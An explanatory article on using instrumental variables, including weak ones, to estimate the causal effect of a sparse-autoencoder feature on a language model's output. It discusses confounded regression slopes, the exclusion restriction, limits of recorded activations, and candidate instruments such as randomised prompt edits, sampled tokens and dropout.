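# Estimating how much an internal feature drives a model's behaviour with weak instrumental variables

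## What is being estimated, and how would an instrument help?

Interpretability researchers study the internal computations of neural networks to explain their outputs. Much of this work concerns features, the properties of an input that a network represents internally, such as the formality of a message. A researcher who has found a feature usually wants to know how strongly it drives the output. The direct way to measure this is to change the feature while the network runs and see how the output changes. A researcher who has only recordings of past runs must infer the effect from them, which is difficult because whatever raised the feature on a given input may also have affected the output in another way.

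An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation that affects the output only through the feature. Economists have used instruments for about a century to estimate causal effects when they could not run the ideal experiment. An instrument is weak if its effect on the feature is small relative to sampling noise, and statisticians have an extensive theory of that case. No published study appears to apply weak-instrument inference to a language model's activations, so the worked example below uses a derivation and invented numbers.

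### Activations, features and interventions

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Let h be the list at one layer and one token. The entries of h, called neurons, are hard to use as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes how researchers have turned from neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Researchers usually measure a feature as the component of h along one such direction d, which is the dot product d·h.

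A popular tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few active features from a large learned list. As *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) sets out, an encoder first turns the activation into a list of feature values z, and a decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

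Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the W and b terms are learned weights. Training pushes ĥ towards h while a penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. Each feature j has its own direction d_j in the decoder, and z_j is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activation.

The standard SAE training objective contains no term for what the language model does with h, so Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as a correlational method. An SAE can show that a pattern recurs in the activations, but not whether the pattern affects the reply. Saying that a feature *controls* a capability is a claim about causal influence inside the model, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

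Researchers can gather evidence for such a claim in two ways. They can collect observational data, which means running the model normally and recording its inputs, activations and outputs. Or they can intervene: they edit an internal value during the run and let the later layers compute from the edited value. Three edits are common:

- Steering adds a chosen vector. In *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) the new activation is h + c·d_j, where the number c sets the strength.
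- Ablation removes the feature. The experiments in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) do this by subtracting the feature's decoder contribution from h at each token.
- Patching replaces the value with the one the network computed on another input.

If d has length 1, steering by c raises d·h by c, so "one unit more of the feature" has a definite meaning.

In practice, researchers tend to observe features before intervening on them. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model, using SAEs with 131,072 features. For every feature, they computed how much more often it was active on words used in a slang sense ("That movie was straight fire") than on the same words used literally. At layer 20, ten features ranked in the top hundred for each of English, Hebrew and Russian. The researchers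 then averaged the ten directions into a single vector and added multiples of it while the model completed open-ended sentences. In six other languages that were not used to select the features, mean formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Another language model scored formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62). However, steering with random features did not reproduce the shift.

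The causal claim here depends on the steering experiment, because the activation frequencies alone could not support it. Kialy and colleagues held the target word fixed, but they acknowledge that slang and literal uses of a word can still differ in meaning, topic and affect. A feature might respond to any of these differences.

A feature's regression slope in recorded data can be much larger than the model's measured response to steering that feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features by the size of these slopes and then steered them by small steps. In all four models they studied, the median slope was more than a hundred times the measured response.

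### Why the slope in recorded data misleads

Suppose a researcher has a direction for formal tone and only observational data. Let A be the component of the activation along that direction at the last token of the prompt. Let Y be the log-odds of a polite reply, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the model's probability of answering politely. Both are measured as deviations from their averages. The researcher wants to estimate β, the amount Y would change if A rose by one unit and nothing else about the run changed except as a result. A steering experiment that raised A by one unit would also measure β, provided the response is linear.

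The obvious estimate is the slope from an ordinary least squares (OLS) regression of Y on A over many recorded prompts, but prompt content affects both variables. A letter to a bank manager produces a high A, and it also makes a polite reply more likely through other features, such as those for business correspondence or for a stranger as the addressee. A text message to a friend produces low values of A and of these other features. A and Y would therefore rise and fall together even if no later layer used the formal-tone direction. An association that arises because something else affects both variables is called confounding.

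A two-equation model makes the size of the error explicit:

A = πZ + V
Y = βA + ε

Z is the instrument, which the next part of the argument uses, and the coefficient π is its effect on A. V is everything else that affects A, and ε is everything that affects Y other than through A. Neither term has to involve chance. For a fixed prompt the network computes the same p every time, and V and ε mostly represent the rest of the prompt's content. Much of that content enters both terms, so they are correlated. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, gives the same model in matrix form for any number of features and instruments, and allows for this correlation.

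Let Z, V and ε each have variance 1, let V and ε have covariance 0.8, and set π = 0.02 and β = 0.5. Z is unrelated to V and ε. As the number of prompts grows, the OLS slope tends to

cov(A,Y)/var(A) = β + cov(A,ε)/var(A)
= 0.5 + 0.8/(0.02² + 1)
= 0.5 + 0.8/1.0004
≈ 1.30

The true effect is 0.5, but the OLS estimate is more than two and a half times as large. Raising A by one unit would increase the chance of a polite answer to a prompt from 50 to about 62 per cent, whereas the OLS estimate implies an increase to 79 per cent.

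More data will not correct the estimate, because it converges to 1.30. A good fit does not show that the estimate is right either. With these numbers, A explains about 82 per cent of the variance of Y, which most researchers would find encouraging. If β were zero, the slope would still converge to 0.80, and a feature with no effect would appear to have a strong one. If β were −0.5, meaning that the feature made polite replies less likely, the slope would converge to +0.30, which has the wrong sign.

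A researcher who could measure the confounder would add it to the regression. Suppose a single number C summarised the relevant prompt content, and V and ε were each √0.8·C plus independent noise of variance 0.2. These assumptions reproduce the variances and covariance above, and a regression of Y on both A and C would return 0.5. But no single known number captures the content of real prompts, and omitting part of that content from the regression leaves part of the bias.

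### The three conditions on an instrument

Estimating the effect of A with an instrument doesn't require measuring the confounders, because the estimate uses only a part of the variation in A that is unrelated to them.

Let Z be a randomised edit to the prompt. Suppose every prompt contains the same instruction, and a fair coin decides whether that instruction uses "do not" (Z = +1) or "don't" (Z = −1). Z then has mean 0 and variance 1, as the statistical model requires. On average, "do not" raises A by 0.02 and "don't" lowers it by 0.02, while other differences between prompts give A a standard deviation of about 1. The edit changes only the input text and does not directly set any internal value, so the recordings still count as observational data.

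Z is a valid instrument if it meets three conditions.

*Relevance.* Z must move the feature, so cov(Z,A) ≠ 0, which here means π ≠ 0. The researcher can check this by regressing A on Z. A nonzero π is enough for the algebra that follows, but a π as small as 0.02 makes the instrument weak unless the sample is very large.

*Independence* requires Z to be unrelated to the confounders. Setting Z by a fair coin ensures this, because the odds are the same for bank letters and messages to friends. Without the coin, the condition would probably fail, since people writing to bank managers are more likely to write "do not".

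The *exclusion restriction* requires Z to affect the output only through the feature. This is a claim about how the network works, and randomising Z does not ensure that it holds. It would fail if, for example, the contraction also affected the reply through a feature for casual punctuation, or because the model tends to copy the style of its instructions.

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls the exclusion restriction the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions. One of his examples shows how it can fail despite perfect randomisation. In an experiment on influenza vaccination, researchers sent reminder letters to randomly selected physicians and used the letters as an instrument for whether patients were vaccinated. A physician who got the letter might also have advised patients to avoid exposure to the virus. The letter would then have affected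 hospital visits without any change in vaccination. Similarly, assigning a prompt edit by coin flip makes the two groups of prompts alike, but it doesn't limit the internal routes through which the edit can affect the model's behaviour.

In the two-equation model, independence and exclusion together amount to cov(Z,ε) = 0. Independence rules out a shared cause of Z and ε. Exclusion is why Z has no term of its own in the equation for Y.

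### From the conditions to an estimate

The estimator follows in a few lines. Start with the covariance of the instrument and the output, and substitute the equation for Y:

cov(Z,Y) = cov(Z, βA + ε)
= β·cov(Z,A) + cov(Z,ε)
= β·cov(Z,A)

The last step uses independence and exclusion, which make cov(Z,ε) zero. Relevance makes cov(Z,A) nonzero, so both sides can be divided by it:

β = cov(Z,Y)/cov(Z,A)

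The covariance of V and ε, the source of all the trouble, appears nowhere in the result.

In the example, cov(Z,A) = π·var(Z) = 0.02 and cov(Z,Y) = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Their ratio is 0.5, the true effect. Comparing the two outcomes of the coin flip is a simpler way to do the same calculation. Prompts with "do not" have an average A that is 0.04 higher than prompts with "don't", and an average Y that is 0.02 higher. If the edit affects the reply only through A, the 0.04 rise in A must have produced the 0.02 rise in Y, which is an effect of 0.5 per unit.

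Each half of the ratio has a name. The regression of A on Z is the first stage, with slope π. The regression of Y directly on Z is the reduced form. Substituting the first equation of the model into the second gives

Y = βπZ + (βV + ε)

so the reduced form has slope βπ, here 0.01. Ordinary regression is adequate for both, because Z is unrelated to V and to ε. Londschien uses this fact to explain why the method works: with π fixed, each slope converges to its true value as the sample grows, and so the reduced-form slope divided by the first-stage slope converges to β.

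Two-stage least squares (2SLS), the standard estimator, reaches the same number by another path and extends to several instruments. In stage one, regress A on Z and keep the fitted values:

π̂ = cov(Z,A)/var(Z),  Â = π̂Z

Â is the part of the feature that the instrument predicts. In stage two, regress Y on Â instead of A:

β̂ = cov(Â,Y)/var(Â)
= π̂·cov(Z,Y)/(π̂²·var(Z))
= cov(Z,Y)/(π̂·var(Z))
= cov(Z,Y)/cov(Z,A)

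With one feature and one instrument, then, 2SLS is the ratio. With several instruments, such as a contraction in one sentence and a choice of greeting in another, stage one predicts A from all of them at once. If Z is now the matrix with one column per instrument, and P = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ is the matrix that turns any variable into its fitted values from a regression on the instruments, the estimator is

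β̂ = (AᵀPA)⁻¹AᵀPY

When the instruments are uncorrelated with one another, the two-stage least squares estimate is a weighted average of their separate ratios, with more weight on instruments that explain more of the variation in A. Its standard error must use the residuals Y − β̂A, calculated from the actual feature. If a researcher runs the second stage as an ordinary regression, the printed standard error will be wrong because it uses Y − β̂Â, calculated from the fitted values of the feature.

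The derivation treats β as the same for every prompt, but in a real network it surely varies. Suppose that prompt i has effect β_i and response π_i to the edit, and that the coin is independent of both. The ratio then equals the average of β_i·π_i divided by the average of π_i. This is a weighted average of the effects, with more weight on prompts where A responds more strongly to the edit. If the edit raises A on some prompts and lowers it on others, some weights are negative and the result is hard to interpret. Imbens therefore lists a further assumption, monotonicity, under which the instrument never pushes different cases in opposite directions. This assumption is unnecessary in the textbook linear model because the effect there is constant.

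Economists developed instruments in the 1920s to separate supply from demand, which together determine market prices and quantities. Later researchers found instruments in natural experiments, such as a draft lottery that made some men more likely than others to serve in the military.

Imbens applies the ratio to real data in an example from the older tradition, using 111 days of whiting sales by one dealer at the Fulton fish market in New York to estimate how demand responds to price. A regression of log quantity on log price gives a slope of −0.54, but price was not set at random, since a day with a high price may have been a day with many buyers. Storms at sea can serve as an instrument because they make fish harder to catch but give buyers no evident reason to want more or less of it. On stormy days log price was 0.34 higher and log quantity 0.36 lower, and the ratio, before rounding,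 is −1.08. That is twice the regression slope, but its standard error of 0.46 makes it much less precise. A crowd of buyers raises price and quantity together, much as formal content raises A and Y together, so in both examples confounding pushes the regression slope upwards. This brings the negative effect of price closer to zero, so that it looks too small, and makes the positive effect of formal tone look too large.

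### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers in interpretability and in causal inference use the word "faithfulness" for unrelated things. In interpretability, it describes explanations such as circuits, which are subsets of a network's components proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use it to mean how well a circuit captures the full model's behaviour. They add that the field uses even this sense inconsistently. Some researchers want the circuit to include components that work against the behaviour, while others want only those that help performance on the task.

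In causal inference, causal faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only where their causal graph requires it, never because effects cancel.

The running example can be changed so that the data violate causal faithfulness. Suppose formal prompts were mostly complaints, and the model tended to reply curtly to complaints for reasons unrelated to tone, so that the covariance of V and ε was −0.5002 instead of 0.8. The OLS slope would then tend to 0.5 − 0.5002/1.0004 = 0. A and Y would be uncorrelated, and independent if the variables were normally distributed, even though A still raised Y by 0.5 per unit. An account of the network that included this effect could still be perfectly faithful in the interpretability sense. The instrument would be unaffected, because cov(Z,Y) would still be 0.01 and cov(Z,A) 0.02.

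## What can recorded activations show about a feature's effect without an instrument?

Unlike an economist, who rarely observes everything that affects an outcome, a researcher who studies a language model can save every number the model computes, so no confounder has to go unmeasured. In practice, ordinary regression with many control variables still usually doesn't recover a feature's effect, and some of the reasons also limit instruments.

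### Confounding when every activation is on record

In a standard language model, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and the later layers compute the output Y from that total alone. Let H be the residual stream across all token positions at one layer, and let F be the rest of the computation. Then Y = F(H), with no noise term. H must include every position because later layers can copy information from one token to another.

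The error term ε in the two-equation model of the previous section now has a concrete meaning. It is the effect of everything in H apart from the feature A. If F is linear, W is the rest of H, and g lists the effects of its coordinates, then

Y = βA + g·W

Here ε is g·W, so a feature's confounders are the other features that fire with it, such as the business correspondence feature in the formal-tone example.

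*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusals, where an earlier layer may encode a concept that affects both a refusal and the activations that predict it. If H is complete, that concept can reach the output only through H, so the researcher has recorded it in some form. The difficulty is separating the concept's effect from that of A.

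### Why controlling for everything else fails

Gemma-2-9B computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so H has 53,760 coordinates for a prompt of fifteen tokens. A regression with more coefficients than prompts can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Y contains no noise, so if F were linear, 53,761 prompts would be enough to determine every coefficient exactly, as long as H varied in every direction across them.

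But F is curved, so a regression slope can differ from the rate at which the output changes with the feature at every actual prompt. Suppose a feature equals −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is its cube. The slope between the two points is 1, but the output's rate of change at each point is 3. In a regression with many coordinates, the curvature that the straight-line fit misses acts like noise.

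These errors grow when the control variables almost determine the feature, a condition called near-collinearity. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1−R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the controls predict. Guo and colleagues estimated it for features in four language models and found medians between 78 and 142. At 78, the controls predict 98.7 per cent of the feature's variance, and the regression needs about 78 times as many prompts for the same precision as it would if the feature varied independently of them. The factor exceeded 10, a common warning level, for at least 96 per cent of the features in every model.

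The last obstacle would remain even with perfect measurement and unlimited computing power: prompts reveal how F behaves only in the directions in which they differ. Guo and colleagues turn this into a proof. Let S be the set of directions spanned by the differences between recorded activations. Choose any vector ζ perpendicular to S and any recorded activation x₁, and define a second function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

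For every recorded x, the difference x − x₁ lies in S, so the added term is zero. F and F_ζ give identical outputs on every recorded prompt, so every correlation, rank test and regression slope is the same for both. But their gradients differ by ζ everywhere. If an edit changes the activation by ū on average, its effect is larger by ζ·ū under F_ζ than under F. If ū is not entirely in S, some choice of ζ makes the effect under F_ζ equal to any given number. The researcher therefore cannot determine even the sign of the effect from the recordings without other grounds for ruling out F_ζ.

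How often this matters depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, correct answer and token length, because a slope estimated across all prompts for a task would mostly reflect differences between answers and lengths. Each evaluation group had at most eleven prompts, so S had at most ten dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside S. This result was almost inevitable with so few prompts in a space of thousands of dimensions, so it is little evidence about natural text as a whole. Millions of varied prompts might span every direction, in which case the proof would no longer apply, but curvature and near-collinearity would still be problems.

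### How far the slopes miss

To measure the error, Guo and colleagues first had to say exactly which effect they wanted. They call their estimand, the quantity to be estimated, the *intervention attribution*:

α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

Δ(H) is the edit that an intervention makes to the activation, ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and E is the average over prompts. For steering by one unit along d, α is the average of d·∇F(H), which equals β when the response is linear. Ablation removes whatever amount of the feature is present, so its edit varies from prompt to prompt. Computing the gradient takes the model's weights and one backward pass per prompt, so a researcher with only recorded activations and outputs cannot do it.

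Guo and colleagues compared α with the change that a regression would predict. They regressed the output on the feature, a procedure that interpretability researchers call fitting a probe, and multiplied the slope by the average change that the edit makes to the feature. The gap then splits exactly:

predicted change − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. In the cube example, the regression predicts a change of 1 for a unit edit while α is 3, so the residual is −2.

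The omitted-variable term is confounding in the sense of the previous section. Suppose two coordinates are equal on every prompt and only the second affects the output, with an effect of 1. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate alone does not change the output.

The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it. Suppose a feature x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes nothing on the first half and removes 2 units on the second, where the gradient is 1, so α, averaged over all prompts, is −1. The regression slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the predicted change is only −0.5. The covariance is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt.

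The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts, using a statistical method that ranks features by importance in recorded data, and evaluated them on up to 1,755 other prompts. The table's middle three columns give median absolute sizes relative to the regression slope, for a steering edit of one unit. The last two show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of a measured ablation effect.

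| Model | Feature–task pairs | Attribution | Stein residual | Omitted-variable term | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 61% | 51% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 92% | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 73% | 46% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 58% | 41% | 97% | 35% |

The slopes were typically more than twenty times the attribution, and curvature contributed at least as much to this gap as confounding did. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because if slope and attribution had been equal, noise would have produced median ratios of attribution to slope of 7 to 23 per cent, well above those observed.

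The slope got the sign right much less often than a coin toss would, because the scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression used the feature's value at the last token only, so it predicted no change when the feature fired earlier in the prompt but not there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% or more of the selected pairs had an appreciable attribution but a predicted change of zero or nearly zero.

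Averaging the feature over all positions removed almost all of these blanks. The averaged predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. They were also typically three to eighteen times too large. This suggests that the slopes often carried little information about the sign, not that they were reliably wrong.

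The gradient describes the effect of small edits, and its predictions worsen as the edits grow. When the researchers steered by an amount equal to the feature's largest recorded activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent of the selected pairs. At five times that amount, the share was 65 to 74 per cent.

The choice of measure also changes which features a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts, in 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or slope. The advantage of attribution over the statistical importance method was less certain, and on Gemma-2-2B the statistical importance method did better on average.

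### What this implies for instruments

Guo and colleagues do not discuss instruments, but their construction applies to them unchanged. An instrument adds another recorded variable, Z, but no outputs for activations that never occurred. F and F_ζ give the same output for every activation in the data, whatever the value of Z, so both produce the same first stage, reduced form and two-stage least squares estimate.

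A small example shows where the missing information has to come from. Suppose a second coordinate B equals A on every prompt, and switching from "don't" to "do not" raises both by 0.04. Three different networks would fit the same recordings:

F₁ = 0.5A
F₂ = 0.5B
F₃ = 3A − 2.5B

In all three networks, the switch raises Y by 0.02, so the instrumental-variable estimate is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Steering A up by one unit while leaving B alone would change Y by 0.5 in the first network, 0 in the second and 3 in the third. The estimate is right only for F₁, where the edit affects the output through A alone. The exclusion restriction is an assumption about F that rules out the other two networks. The recordings can't show whether it holds, because they would be the same in all three.

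The general formula has the same form. Suppose that F is linear with gradient γ and that the prompt edit shifts the average activation by a vector δ. Split δ into its part along d, which has length 1, and a remainder r perpendicular to d. The instrumental-variable estimate then tends to

γ·δ/(d·δ) = γ·d + γ·r/(d·δ)

The first term is the effect of steering along d. The second term is zero only if the rest of the shift has no net effect on the output.

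An instrument still has advantages over a regression. With a randomised instrument, only features that the edit changes can cause bias, and there may be far fewer of these than features that vary with A across prompts. An instrument can also avoid much of the error from curvature. If the edit shifts each prompt's activation only slightly, the estimate reflects how the output responds to small changes on each prompt, rather than the slope of a line fitted across prompts that differ in many ways.

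### Is a feature a well-defined treatment?

So far "raise the feature by one unit" has had a single meaning, because steering along a known direction d leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. A prompt edit that raises A by the same amount also changes other coordinates, and which ones change depends on the edit. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, examines causal inference when a variable can be changed in several ways that have different effects.

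Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). Among people with a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 for those with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for those with the reverse. Setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial would give a number that depended on the drug used, and no one could tell this from the trial. Recorded data also give a single number. In the example, 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease, a figure that depends on how often each combination occurs naturally. Spirtes and Scheines consider the full range, or "can't tell", an acceptable answer, and a single number without a warning misleading.

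Two prompt edits that both raise formal tone are like two cholesterol drugs. If their ratios differ, each ratio may correctly describe the effect of its own edit without measuring β. This ambiguity disappears if only the total matters. In a second version of the example, both combinations give a probability of 0.3, so it makes no difference how a medium total is reached. Similarly, a feature meets this condition if the output depends on the activation only through A, once the other things an edit might move are taken into account.

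Steering avoids this ambiguity, but the researcher must first choose d, and SAEs of different sizes offer different choices. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The researchers matched features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features to it had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so those features carried information that it had missed.

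Because of these gaps, a regression that controls for every feature in an SAE does not control for everything in H, and a confounder may be among the features that the SAE lacks. Controlling for the raw activations would include that confounder, but would introduce the near-collinearity described above.

Larger SAEs can instead merge features that occur together, because merging them lowers the penalty that keeps most features at zero. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, whereas a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". To look for such mergers in an SAE with 49,152 features, they trained a second SAE on its feature directions. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four components on average and explained 55 per cent of the variance. The direction for Albert Einstein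 split into components for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Steering along it would presumably affect several of these concepts at once.

The size of the SAE seems to matter more than the training run, since 94 per cent of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. But the study covered only two language models, and the researchers chose the thresholds after exploring the data.

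The recorded value of a feature can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how one concept can be spread over several features, and how a specialised feature can absorb a broader property. For example, a feature for legal letters might also represent formality, so that the general feature for formal tone is zero on a solicitor's letter. A regression would then treat a very formal prompt as having no formality.

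An effect is still a definite quantity once a researcher fixes a direction and a way of moving along it, and the researcher can report it as the effect of that edit. Guo and colleagues repeated their comparison with a second SAE for three of their models and again found slopes far larger than the attribution, so that finding does not depend on one choice of features. A researcher can also use a single neuron as the feature. The network's architecture fixes its neurons, so a different SAE cannot split or merge them, but researchers still have to test whether a given neuron stands for one property.

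### Do researchers state what their causal claims assume?

Economists who estimate an effect from observational data usually have to state the assumptions that justify a causal reading. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs and related methods, and none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Only two clearly separated the measure from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

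The sample cannot show how common this is, because Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately. Only one person coded them. In a larger audit of thirty papers, two coders also found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly ever appear. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evidence for the missing sections therefore comes from the ten full papers.

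Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They do not ask authors to use instrumental variables. The list for a regression slope would include the assumption that no omitted feature both varies with A and affects the output, and the list for an instrument would include the exclusion restriction.

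## What could serve as an instrument inside a neural network?

Anything that changes a run of a language model changes some of its activations, so there are many candidate instruments. Many are relevant, and researchers can randomise some, but most fail the exclusion restriction because of how layers pass information to one another.

### How a change can bypass the feature

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum for all later layers to read, unless one of them happens to add its opposite. Suppose a prompt edit changes what layer 5 adds, and layer 10 uses this to compute the formal-tone feature A. The edit then reaches the reply by at least two paths:

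edit → layer 5 → layer 10 → feature A → later layers → reply

edit → layer 5 → rest of the residual stream → later layers → reply

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a two-layer network to separate the direct effect of changing a component, which goes straight to the output, from the indirect effect, which passes through other components. An upstream component can serve as an instrument for A only if all its paths to the output that avoid A, both the direct path and those through other features, have a combined effect of zero.

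A single feature is one direction among thousands in the residual stream, so an upstream change nearly always has somewhere else to go.

### Randomised prompt edits

In the running example, a coin flip decides whether each prompt contains "do not" or "don't". A researcher who can choose the inputs could instead run both versions of every prompt as a minimal pair. The two versions differ only in that edit, so any differences in A and Y come from it.

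Pairing, or running both versions of each prompt, can make a weak instrument strong. In the example, the edit shifts A by 0.04, while A has a standard deviation of about 1 across prompts. With 10,000 separate prompts, half in each version, the shift is only 2 standard errors from zero. Suppose the shift within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With the same 10,000 runs split into 5,000 pairs, the shift would be 28 standard errors from zero. Logs of ordinary use seldom contain both versions of a prompt, so a researcher who has only logs usually can't use pairing.

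Pairing does not help satisfy the exclusion restriction, because an edit to the wording rarely changes only one property. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 medical questions about 919 patients, then swapped the patient's gender in each question. The model changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time after the gender swap and 14.1 per cent of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They conclude that every such edit is a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording.

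They also reanalysed a benchmark that had appeared to show that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens, and the edit had a significantly larger effect in only 5 of 120 tests. The method can still detect real effects. It showed a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

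A flip rate counts changes in either direction, but an instrument's bias depends on the average signed change. If the side effects of "do not" make some replies more polite and others less, and these changes cancel across prompts, they add noise to the estimate without biasing it. They do bias it if they mostly go one way. The similar flip rates therefore show that side effects can be as large as the intended effect, but not that they would bias the estimate.

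A researcher might ask a language model to rewrite each prompt more formally, hoping to change little else. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that language models learn which concepts occur together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may also change others correlated with it. A prompt rewritten to sound formal could also become longer, more deferential or more like a business letter.

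### Features in earlier layers

A feature in an earlier layer can predict a later feature well and still be an invalid instrument. Let Z be a layer-5 feature that responds to contractions, and let A be formal tone at layer 10. Z may predict A far better than a coin flip does, because later features are computed from earlier ones. But Z isn't randomised, and it depends on the same prompt content as A and its confounders. For example, Z is low on letters to bank managers, which also activate the business correspondence feature. Z also fails exclusion, because later layers can read it directly from the residual stream.

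Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, proposes a related instrument that comes from earlier in the sequence instead of from an earlier layer. OrthoFormer is a new transformer design, and Luo's theory treats each coordinate of its hidden state h as a series that depends on its own previous value:

h_t = w·h_{t−1} + ε_t

The error ε_t contains a hidden confounder that keeps a fraction ρ of its value from one step to the next. The confounder therefore affects both h_{t−1} and h_t, so ordinary regression overstates w. Luo uses h_{t−k}, the state k steps back, as an instrument for h_{t−1}. The covariance between the instrument and the error shrinks in proportion to ρ^k, so a longer lag comes closer to meeting the independence condition, but it also weakens the instrument. In Luo's simulations, the first-stage F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, fell about tenfold for every two extra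 steps of lag.

The bias of the estimate does not generally shrink like ρ^k, although Luo says it does, because the estimate divides by the covariance between h_{t−k} and h_{t−1}, which also shrinks with k. With w = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and no other noise, ordinary regression tends to 0.966 and the instrument with k = 2 tends to 0.934. As k grows, the estimate approaches 0.9, the persistence of the confounder, rather than the true value of 0.5. Longer lags remove the bias only if the confounder is no more persistent than the state itself.

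All of Luo's experiments use synthetic data in which each coordinate evolves separately. In a standard language model, attention can also carry information directly from earlier tokens to later ones, so h_{t−k} could affect h_t without passing through h_{t−1}.

### Randomness during a run

Language models usually generate text by drawing each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Suppose a model is about to write either "do not" or "don't". Given the text so far, the draw is independent of everything else, like the coin in the running example. But if the model writes "do not" nine times in ten after formal text and twice in ten after casual text, the runs with "do not" will tend to have been more formal than the runs with "don't" even before the draw.

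Economists face the same problem when their instruments are not randomised. Imbens describes a study of intensive treatment for heart attacks that used the patient's distance from a hospital with the right facilities as its instrument. Rural patients live further from any hospital, so the researchers adjusted for the distance to the nearest one, but they could not be sure that this was enough. With a language model, adjusting for the sampling probability is enough, because that probability is known and captures everything that influenced the draw. A researcher can compare runs that had the same probability, or weight each run by the inverse of the probability of its draw.

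Sampled tokens are randomised text edits that already exist in ordinary logs, provided the logs include the token probabilities or the researcher can recompute them. As with prompt edits, the weakness is that the token stays in the text, so the model can use any of its properties at every later position.

Another source of randomness is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes it as multiplicative noise on a layer's activity. If the feature is a single neuron, the choice to drop it meets all three conditions, because the choice is random, has a large effect whenever the neuron is active, and can reach the output only through the neuron's value. If the feature is a direction spread over many neurons, dropout in that layer also changes many other directions.

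Dropout on a single neuron is the best instrument in this list, largely because it amounts to a randomised ablation that the training software has already carried out. But the estimate would describe a network still in training, with many other neurons also dropped. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so runs of the finished model don't contain this variation.

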